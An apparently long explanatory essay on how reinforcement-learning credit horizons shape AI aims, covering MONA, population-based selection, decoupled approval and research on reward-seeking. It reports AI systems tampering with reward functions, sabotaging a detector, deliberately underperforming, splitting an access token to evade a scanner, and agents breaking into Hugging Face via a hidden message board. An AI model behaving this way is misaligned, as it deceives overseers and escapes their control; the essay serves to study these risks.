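Farquhar and colleagues say that a step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could take into account in its next action. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it receives nothing new from outside between tokens. By this definition, a whole reply is one step, however long.

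Training software often treats each token, rather than the whole reply, as an action. The score arrives after the last token, so a discount factor of 0 would give credit only to that token. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 500-token reply would get less than 1% as much credit as the last. Developers therefore usually don't discount within a reply. Training then optimizes each token for future approval, which comes at the end of the reply, but it can still optimize each reply only for its own approval.

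At the other extreme, a step can be a day's work or more, and a developer can make any training look like one-step training by calling a long enough stretch of work one action. Suppose the manager gives the assistant a single score at the end of its ten-week job. The training algorithm could treat the whole job as one action and the score as its immediate reward, and the developer could then report a discount factor of 0. But the assistant has read the manager's comments every week and adjusted to them, so by Farquhar and colleagues' definition it has taken at least ten steps. If the manager has become dependent on the assistant before he gives the score, the setup action is rewarded just as it is under the long rule.

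### Four common methods

The simplest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback on single replies, which optimizes current approval if each reply counts as one action. People compare replies to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which replies people will prefer. The chatbot then answers a collection of prompts, and the algorithm makes replies with high predicted ratings more likely. The reward for each reply is only that reply's score, usually minus a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The prompt may include earlier parts of a conversation, but the reward doesn't include the reply's effect on later parts.

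People supplied the comparisons before this round of training, so the chatbot can't influence them during it. It can still learn to write replies that the reward model overrates.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) extended the method to whole conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. An evaluator compares two complete conversations, and the algorithm credits each reply with its effect on that final judgement, so it follows the long rule with one conversation as the episode. In one of their tests, a model playing a teacher guides a simulated student through a topic. A question that puzzles the student at first but later helps him understand can earn credit, even if someone who saw only the question would mark it down. A remark that makes the evaluator more lenient by the end can also earn credit.

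*Process supervision* means rating each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Whether this amounts to one-step training depends on what the algorithm does with the ratings. Suppose a model can start a three-step solution with either a precise statement, rated 0.9, or a vague one, rated 0.6. After the precise start, the grader can check the other two steps closely and rates them 0.7 each. After the vague start, the grader finds nothing definite to fault in the later steps and rates them 1 each. Training each step on its own rating favors the precise start, while adding up the ratings favors the vague one, by 2.6 to 2.3.

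Two well-known studies of mathematical problem solving use step ratings differently. One version of the method in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) has a model propose several candidates for the next step, keeps the one that a trained grader rates highest, and continues from there. This is close to the short rule. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses step ratings to choose among finished solutions. It scores each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that its steps are correct, so every step affects the choice.

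Step ratings alone don't prevent multi-step reward hacking. In the MONA paper's coding and loan experiments, the agents in ordinary training also received step ratings and still learned multi-step hacks.

The fourth method rewards the final outcome of a long task. A coding agent might read files, edit them and run programs for hours before a set of tests or another model scores the result. One widely used algorithm for assigning credit, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It then makes every token in the above-average attempts more likely and every token in the below-average attempts less likely. R1 mostly answered mathematics and programming questions in a single reply, but developers can apply the same calculation to an agent's whole run.

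Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a programming task, and two of them pass the tests. The algorithm gives every action in the two successful attempts the same credit, so fixing the bug in the first hour gets no more credit than weakening a test in the second hour. This is the long rule without discounting, applied to a task that may take thousands of steps.

The table compares the four methods with MONA.

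| Method | One action | What the algorithm adds together | When the rating comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on single replies | A reply | Nothing beyond that reply's score | After the reply, from a model of earlier raters |
| Multi-turn preference training | A reply | Its effects up to the end of the conversation | After the last reply |
| Process supervision | A step of reasoning | One step's rating or all of them, depending on the algorithm | After each step or after the whole solution |
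| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | A message or command | Everything up to the final score | After the task ends |
| MONA | Whatever the overseer can evaluate | Nothing beyond that step's reward and approval | Before the later consequences are known |

### How one-step training can acquire a longer horizon

Developers usually train several versions of a model, compare them, keep the best and train again. This repeated selection can favour behaviour that the training of each version does not reward.

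Suppose a developer trains two assistants by the one-step rule. One writes flattering reports. The other, through some accident of training, moves the company's figures into a form only it can read. The developer tries each assistant with a different manager for ten weeks and keeps the second because its rating in the last week is higher, 10 to 7. The developer's choice rewards that assistant for making its manager dependent on it, even though no training update did.

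*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection can have this effect. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a system that predicts users' clicks can become more accurate by driving away the users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if a learner wouldn't act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and *revealed* otherwise. They wanted to know which changes to an algorithm would reveal a hidden incentive.

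They designed very simple "unit tests" for this. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Over time, constant cooperation earns 0 a round and constant defection earns −0.5. An agent should cooperate at any γ above 0.5 and defect at γ = 0. Krueger and colleagues count defection as passing the test, because an agent that cooperates is acting on an incentive that its discount factor was supposed to hide. Cooperation corresponds to the setup action here, though it harms nobody.

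Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm at γ = 0 almost always passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, then randomly adjusts training settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained at γ = 0 with the same rewards, but large populations often learned to cooperate.

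Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent selection gives the algorithm more opportunities to copy it.

Selection can favor cooperation simply by measuring performance over a longer period. But the agents also learned to cooperate when selection happened after every round and used only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent's past and present behavior are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it already receives the benefit. In any single round, a constant cooperator earns 0 and a constant defector earns −0.5, so selection favors the cooperator.

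Two further experiments support these explanations. The first replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient algorithm that maximized the total reward over the last few rounds. This produced cooperation only when that total covered more than one round. The second used Q-learning at γ = 0 with no outer process. In three of five runs, the agent continued to cooperate about 80% to 90% of the time.

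Q-learning estimates each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, the agent also sometimes acted at random. An agent that usually cooperates will occasionally defect by chance and earn 0.5, which raises its estimate for defection. If it then starts defecting regularly, each defection follows another and earns −0.5. The estimate falls, and the agent may go back to cooperating. It never compares the two actions fairly, because it usually tries each one after a different previous action.

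### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit raises the score of whichever learner takes its place, so selection no longer favors the one that cooperated.

In our example, the developer would send each assistant to a different manager every week. An assistant that made its first manager dependent would get a 2 for that week, and another assistant would get the later 10s. This works only if the managers don't influence one another and no assistant returns to the same manager before the developer compares the assistants.

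Context swapping reduced cooperation in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary one-step training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendations. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender learned to predict which type of article each user would click. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those from population-based training caused larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%.

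Krueger and colleagues' simulation shows that selecting for accuracy can increase these changes in users, but it can't show how common the changes are on real platforms, because the researchers built them into the simulation. A developer who compares chatbots by how many users return after a month might similarly select for chatbots that influence users, even if every training update is based on only one reply. The user tests that OpenAI ran before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update were also a form of selection.

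Memory between sessions creates a similar difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the agent's last action carries over from one round to the next. A chatbot's notes about a user carry over in the same way. If the chatbot writes notes that make it easier to score well in later sessions, a one-step update gives the earlier session no credit for the later scores. But a developer who compares chatbots after many sessions may keep the one that writes such notes.

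Reusing data from users can also reward past influence. Suppose a chatbot has spent months encouraging some customers to rely on it, and they now rate everything it writes highly. If the developer trains the next version on those ratings, the algorithm credits the latest replies with approval that earlier replies helped to produce. The latest replies probably encourage reliance too, so the new version learns to encourage it more. Having each customer compare two replies to the same message would reduce this error, because the chatbot's past influence would often raise both ratings. This effect is an inference from the small experiments, and no one appears to have measured it in a deployed chatbot.

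### The same ratings, a different result

Krueger and colleagues changed what an agent learned without changing its rewards. Uesato and colleagues argue that feedback alone does not determine what an algorithm optimizes. They found another example in their work on decoupled approval, a method in which an agent asks the overseer about an action drawn independently of the one it takes.

In their example, the two-action world described earlier, the overseer rates work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the observed rating. Decoupled Q-learning needs a further correction there to avoid crediting tampering with the extra points.

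Without the correction, training can go through the following cycle:

1. The agent's estimate for tampering is higher, so it usually tampers and usually asks about tampering. It receives ratings of 10.
2. Occasionally it asks about work while tampering, and receives an 11. The estimate for work slowly rises.
3. The estimate for work overtakes the estimate for tampering, so the agent starts working and asking about work.
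4. The extra 10 points are gone, and work now gets a 1. The estimate for work drops sharply, and the agent goes back to tampering.

The two draws are independent at each step, but both come from the same policy, which changes during training. When the policy favors tampering, both draws are likely to be tampering, so across training, questions about tampering coincide with inflated ratings. Statisticians call it *confounding* when a common cause (here the policy) makes two things vary together even though neither affects the other.

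The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*. The algorithm makes larger updates for actions it rarely queries and smaller ones for actions it queries often. If 5% of queries are about work and 95% are about tampering, an update for work gets 19 times as much weight. The extra points from tampering then affect both estimates equally on average. Uesato and colleagues proved that the gap between the estimates converges to the true difference in approval, which is 1 point in favor of work.

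They trained 100 agents with each version, starting from random estimates. With the correction, 98% of the agents favored work on more than 80% of steps. Without it, only 15% did, and none of the agents trained with ordinary one-step Q-learning did. The uncorrected version often learned to work if its initial estimate for tampering was low enough, because it then rarely tampered and so rarely received the inflated ratings.

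The corrected and uncorrected agents had the same overseer, ratings and discount factor (0), so a description of the objective would not distinguish them. Uesato and colleagues add that modern training systems often have several loss functions, additional training tasks, or optimizers that work over different timescales, which make it harder to say what a system optimizes.

They therefore study the learning process directly, asking whether each update, on average, moves the policy towards actions the overseer prefers, and whether the policy eventually settles on the action he rates highest. Analyzing single updates needs care. In the uncorrected version, the agent can spend most of its training preferring to tamper, even though at every step the average rating it would receive is 1 point higher for asking about work than for asking about tampering.

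### What the laboratories disclose

To tell which of the two a training method optimizes, outsiders would need to know its rewards, discount factor and episode length, and how developers choose between models. The leading labs publish little of this.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained for long-running tasks, and says that such models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. But OpenAI does not say how it calculated the model's reward, whether it discounted later rewards, or how long the training episodes were, so we don't know whether it credited early actions with the final result.

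OpenAI paused access to the model after it repeatedly worked around restrictions. In one case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them again when the program ran. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was not enough, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

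This incident also shows a problem with one-step approval. An overseer who rated each action separately might have approved the two harmless-looking pieces, although a more careful overseer would have asked why the model was disguising them. One-step training would not have credited those actions with the later success, but it would still have reinforced them if the overseer rated them highly.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most advanced). OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use.

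*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports several of the proposed measures. Developers should avoid rewarding models for reward hacks, penalize attempts to exploit the test environment, and check the training data. They should also keep records of agents' activity that the agents can't alter, and hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it for a better score. These graders are language models that score a record of the agent's work, and their scores help determine its reward.

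Most of these measures are meant to correct the reward, secure the records or make bad behaviour easier to detect, and none shortens the horizon over which training adds up reward. Correcting the reward whenever an agent exploits it, which Farquhar and colleagues call "patching", works only if someone notices the bad behaviour.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it had cut its frontier-training computers off from the internet. If this containment works, an agent in training can't email an employee or influence the public, so it has fewer setup actions available, even if its reward would still favor them.

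Anthropic has described where its feedback comes from in more detail than how its algorithms add it up. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback, training based on written principles, and training for selected character traits. A developer could use any of these to maximize either approval of the current action or future approval.

Google was a little more specific in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, writing that the models had learned through reinforcement learning in environments that required multi-step actions and tool use. This suggests long episodes, but MONA also runs agents through whole episodes before splitting them into separate steps for training. The description therefore doesn't establish which rule Google used.

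Rohin Shah, of the MONA team, estimated on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that "we" were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, not over a year. He may have meant the field as a whole rather than Google DeepMind. He didn't say how training assigned credit within that week. If it credited the final result to every action, an agent could benefit from several days of preparation.

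No laboratory appears to have reported using MONA or decoupled approval to train a model it has released. For MONA, this fits the advice Farquhar and colleagues gave in January 2025. Laboratories keep most details of their training private, so some may use either method without reporting it.

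## Do trained models keep to the time horizon of their training?

Even if we knew every detail of a model's training method, including how many steps of approval the algorithm adds together, we wouldn't know how far ahead the trained model looks when it chooses an action. A worker paid by the day can plan for old age. Likewise, a model whose actions were scored one at a time in training could have aims that reach years ahead, or no aims about ratings at all.

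### Three assistants with the same ratings

Suppose an assistant's training consists of separate one-week jobs, and the manager has learned to see through flattery. He gives an honest report a 6 and everything else less. Training could produce any of these assistants:

- The *rating-seeker* wants the highest rating for whatever it is doing now. It writes honest reports because they score best.
- The *habit-follower* gives no thought to ratings. Training has strengthened its tendency to write honest reports, so it writes them.
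- The *planner* wants something in the distant future, such as a permanent say in the company's decisions. It writes honest reports because developers retrain or replace assistants that get poor ratings.

All of them get a 6 every week, so the ratings give the training algorithm no reason to prefer one to another.

The differences appear after training, when the developer gives each assistant a ten-week job and a chance to make its manager dependent on it. If the manager would rate the setup week a 2, the rating-seeker and the habit-follower both write the honest report. If he would rate it an 8, the rating-seeker takes the setup action, but the habit-follower still writes the report if its habits carry over to the new job. The planner takes the setup action in both cases if it expects to get away with it.

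*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* draws a similar but more general distinction. *Fitness-seekers* want influence over the deployed model's behaviour, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. *Schemers* want long-term power and perform well in training to get it. *Kludges* are collections of narrower tendencies that score well in training, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. The best-adapted versions of all three behave the same way in training.

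If the planner tried the setup action during a one-week job, it would get a 2, and one-step training would make that action less likely. Training on the return from ten-week jobs would reinforce the same action. But we can't predict what the one-step correction would change inside the model. It might make the planner give less weight to the future, or it might teach the planner to wait until training is over to take that action.

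Something other than ratings could also favour one assistant. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, because it must seek good scores only as long as they serve its long-term goal. Training never requires it to act on that condition, so the condition may fade and leave a model that simply seeks good scores. This is a conjecture about how networks develop.

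Simple agents can behave as though they keep to their training horizon. In REALab, one-step agents tampered with a register when they came across one but didn't go looking for one. Those agents had learned only to act in a small simulated world, whereas a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text about people who make long-term plans before approval training begins.

### How longer aims could arise

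In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term *incentivized episode* for the period that training directly pressures a model to care about. Under one-step training, this period is a single step, however long the whole task takes.

Carlsmith describes two ways a model could come to care about what happens afterwards. It might acquire a long-term goal for unrelated reasons, and that goal might then give it a reason to do well in training. Or training might push the model towards such a goal because this is an easy way to raise its scores. Many long-term goals would motivate the model to do well in training, since power helps with most of them and good performance may lead to power.

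He also thinks short episodes can encourage long-term aims if developers use them to teach long-term concerns. For example, a laboratory training a chatbot to be harmless may rate only short conversations, but it wants the chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years.

The same reasoning applies to foresight approval, where an overseer rates each action by its long-term usefulness. The model may learn to predict his ratings, or it may adopt his long-term ends as its own goals and eventually pursue them in ways he would reject. The MONA experiments measured only how agents behaved on the tasks they were trained on, so they don't show whether this happens.

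A model may also treat an episode as ending at a different point than its developers intended. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match one transcript. If a model gets a separate reward for checking its own work, the checking is a new episode. A model that pursues reward for the episode has little time to take control of anything if it treats one short task as the episode, but much longer if it treats its whole deployment as one. Repeated selection among trained models could also lengthen the time horizon, even if every training update uses only one step.

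### Defining one-step thinking

Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah agreed that one-step training doesn't necessarily produce one-step thinking, and Shah didn't consider one-step thinking a major benefit of the method.

In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe deception as giving up reward now for reward later, so an agent that never makes such trades would seem to have no motive to deceive. They test this idea with a button that, when pressed, gains the agent 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 in the next. An agent that thinks one step at a time should always press it. Refusing resembles the setup action, because the agent accepts a lower score now for a higher one later.

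Xu and Hubinger found several reasons why an agent that cares only about its present score might still refuse:

- **Its choices are linked.** Suppose the agent expects its earlier self to have reasoned exactly as it does now. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably pressed it too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refuses, it probably has 0.
- **It doesn't know which step it is in.** Suppose pressing instead costs 10 points to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being one of them expects to lose by pressing.
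- **It has an unusual aim.** An agent could care only about the present step and want, in that step, to leave the button alone. Some one-step aim fits any series of actions, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted never guarantees that it is safe.

A language model could easily be in the second situation, because it often can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. It might then behave deceptively in training because the possible benefit in deployment outweighs the downside.

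Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent never cooperates with copies of itself and always assumes it knows which step it is in. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets several of their conditions. But an agent that follows it can have a reason to rewrite itself to follow a different theory.

In the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger proposed a positive definition of a one-step thinker as one whose objective concerns only its own action, not the action's effects on the world. For example, a model might aim to give the answer closest to the one HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary system in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of himself, who can consult further copies. The model may have to reason about events years away, because HCH's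 answer would take them into account. But deceiving people wouldn't bring the model's answer closer to HCH's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that this could work for the tasks he considered important, such as designing a nanotechnological system that has planned effects over hours and days. He argued that the problem itself requires foresight, so it doesn't matter whether the parts of the AI look short-sighted. He endorsed another reader's summary of his view, which was that an AI whose plans reliably bring about specific distant effects must have reasoned about those effects.

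Hubinger agreed with that summary but denied that such reasoning requires a distant goal. Another participant, trying to represent Yudkowsky's position, objected that closely imitating a far-sighted process would also reproduce any tendency to deceive, while imitating it poorly would lose the useful abilities. Hubinger replied that developers should choose something honest to imitate. They would still need to find one that is also capable enough, and he thought HCH itself probably was not.

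Carlsmith answers Yudkowsky by distinguishing between recognizing a good plan and inventing one. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. An AI suggests one step at a time and cares only about how the person rates the current suggestion. If the person can recognize good suggestions, the AI's best way to get high ratings is to propose steps that really lead to the billion. If the AI can fool the person, Carlsmith expects it to propose plans that look good but fail, which are less dangerous than plans for a takeover.

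The example shows that long-range reasoning is compatible with a short-range aim, but not that one-step training would produce this combination. Carlsmith acknowledges that developers may not have enough control over their models' goals, and that a powerful short-term agent might be fairly easy to turn into a long-term one.

### Do trained models pursue ratings at all?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but is not what trained agents pursue. An agent can be trained with reward without thinking about reward or wanting it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes this as the view that reward "chisels" context-dependent patterns of thinking into an AI. If this view is right, training would typically produce something like the habit-follower. The discount factor would still matter, because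 one-step training would not strengthen a habit of taking setup actions that the overseer rates badly.

Redwood Research considers reward-seeking plausible because a single, simple goal can lead to high scores in every training environment. But a reward-seeking model could aim for either the highest possible score for the whole episode or only the largest possible credit for its current action. When a language model gets one score at the end of a task, and there is no discounting, every action gets credit equal to that score, so training doesn't favor either aim over the other.

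MONA can separate approval of the current action from future approval because it gives each action its own approval. Redwood Research suggests using it to produce models that care only about credit for the current action, since taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible. For real tasks, developers could then set the approval to 0 and let every action share the final score. The model would work towards that score as well as an ordinary reward-seeker does, but it would also have the usual incentive to take setup actions during the task, which Farquhar and colleagues wanted to remove.

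Another possibility is an *influence-seeker*, a model whose goal is for its own way of thinking to survive into the deployed model, even if it gets less reward as a result. Redwood Research warns that developers could produce one by accident if they repeatedly train away the reward-seeking they notice. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

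### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of how far such tendencies spread. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit. In the easiest, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. The researchers then gave it access to code that included its own reward function, which it couldn't edit during training.

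The model overwrote the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of these it also tried to hide the change. A model that had not trained on the exploitable tasks never overwrote it in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to exploit the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. A tendency rewarded in one setting had spread to another, though rarely. The result provides little evidence about the model's time horizon, because a new reward function might raise the current score or all later ones.

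*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) used coding environments from Anthropic's real training. The researchers used extra documents or instructions to teach a model about ways to cheat in such environments, then trained it in ones where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to behave badly elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to help with a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

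The sabotaged detector would not have been used to score the task the model was working on, so weakening it could not have raised the model's score. This suggests the model had a goal beyond the episode, such as protecting later models that cheat. But it may instead have learned that it was the kind of AI that undermines its developers. It was also an experimental model that researchers had prepared to learn to cheat.

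Another result fits the second explanation better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour spread much less. The algorithm still added together the same number of steps of reward, but the instruction changed what cheating implied about the model, which apparently had a large effect on what it learned to do elsewhere.

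### Reasoning about the grader

In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied how models reason about being scored. They examined versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before its safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model is given.

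Metagaming increased during this training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. The researchers also ran some of the evaluations from the Anthropic study and found no misaligned behaviour, but o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this period.

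In one example, the model had to copy its private survey answers for a safety board, which would deny it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. The model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", as a model with a short horizon might. But this is one selected transcript, and the model's reasoning was often hard to connect with its actions.

Another test comes closer to making a model choose between present and future. The model answers questions after being given information that a high score would have an undesirable consequence, such as developers removing its capabilities and not deploying it. A model that maximizes only its present score should still answer as well as it can. Late in capabilities training, o3 deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples, compared with 10.8% for the released version, which had undergone further training.

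According to OpenAI, concern about deployment or the loss of capabilities seemed to be at least part of the reason, and the behaviour persisted through many variations of the test. This is the best evidence here that a model will sometimes give up a good score because of later consequences. It isn't conclusive, because o3 may have inferred that the test rewarded a low score. The model also answered normally in most samples, so any such concern didn't consistently control its behaviour.

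Safety training makes the written reasoning harder to interpret. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late capabilities stage to 0.7% in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model might have acquired better reasons for behaving well, or it might have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a reader asked about ordinary tasks such as fixing bugs. The reply was that the model often reasoned about the grader just as much on these tasks, and that this didn't settle whether it was pursuing good scores as a means to something else.

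### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs to see how their behaviour changed, so that they would not have to rely on written reasoning. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They did not state these preferences in a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

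In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the work without it. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

> grader gap = rate of broken promises if the grader rewards finishing − rate if the grader rewards honesty

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
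| Early in capabilities training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in capabilities training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On neutral questions of coding style, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose during training. Their tendency to side with other authorities, such as users or a fictional European regulation, changed much less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports a further check on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On one question of coding style, the average gap was 33 points in the original model and 86 in a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The gap changed far less in a similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5.

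These results count against the idea that o3 was purely a habit-follower, since a fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises would not depend so heavily on what the grader rewards. But the experiment can't distinguish a rating-seeker from a planner, because both would do what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another goal. The tested versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the rates don't apply to the released model.

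Sceptics can still argue that siding with the grader is itself a habit. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant argues that Anthropic's Opus behaves as if it is obeying an overpowering urge rather than pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user. He says it is nearly impossible to get Opus to act on facts that would matter for such a goal. A reply cites the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, in which behaviour did change with beliefs, though in different models. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a model can have a strong general habit of finding out what the grader wants and doing it.

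### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared, unsanctioned message board.

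The agents may have mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That would fit the experiments in which models think about their graders, but it wouldn't show which time horizon the agents' aims had. A rating-seeker would want to understand the scorer to do well on the current task, and a planner would want to understand it so that it could pass the evaluation and gain influence later. A habit-follower might also investigate the scorer if doing so had often led to reward in training.

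The length of the attack is also inconclusive. It lasted several days, which could reflect long-term planning, but the agents may have treated the whole evaluation as one episode. Cooperation is similarly ambiguous. An agent might share information because it cares about the other agents' scores, or because it expects useful information in return before its own task ends. OpenAI has also not disclosed how it assigned credit when it trained these agents, so even if we knew their aims, we couldn't compare them with the training horizon.

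### A test for the three assistants

A better test would offer a model a lower rating now in return for control over later ratings. The setting should be unlike anything in its training, because in a familiar one a planner and a rating-seeker may have the same habits as the habit-follower. If honest work gets a 6, these offers would separate the three:

| Offer | Rating-seeker | Habit-follower | Planner |
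|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 now, then control of later ratings | Declines | Declines | Accepts |
| An 8 now, then control of later ratings | Accepts | Declines | Accepts |
| An 8 now for a misleading report, with no control | Accepts | Declines | Accepts if good ratings help its plans |

The researchers should also vary the length of the job. If control brings a 10 every week, a two-week job earns 12 points either way, while a three-week job earns 22 with control and 18 without. A model that maximizes its total rating should then start accepting the first offer at three weeks, while one that maximizes only its current rating should decline it at any length. The researchers could also give the later ratings to a different copy of the model in a separate job. Accepting would then suggest that the model's aim extends beyond the episode, or that it treats its copies as itself.

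To learn whether training sets the horizon, researchers would need to train some copies of a model by the one-step rule and others on the return. They would also need to check that the copies can work out delayed effects. A model that can't might decline control of later ratings only because it doesn't see the benefit. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tests this ability with a simulated buying desk that combines customer retention, supplier reliability and the business's available money.

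Evaluation awareness would distort the results because it gives every kind of assistant a reason to decline the offer. A planner that suspects a test will turn down control to seem trustworthy. A rating-seeker may decide that the evaluator watching the test is the real grader and will reward a refusal. Both would then look like the habit-follower. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by changing models' beliefs through training, and the same method could teach a model about the offer before the test. But their paper also describes models seeing through such choices, including one that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

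Redwood Research proposes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated computer system. A model that wants only reward for the current episode should accept and give itself the maximum reward, even if it knows that developers may then decide not to deploy it. A model that plans beyond the episode should decline, because it wants to be deployed. An acceptance would be more informative than a refusal, though a model might also accept because it regards the offer as a puzzle or a game.

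However, the model has to believe the offer, and it has good reason to suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves. Developers could try to build a reputation for keeping such promises. Redwood Research warns developers not to train a model on the results, because a reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the offer.
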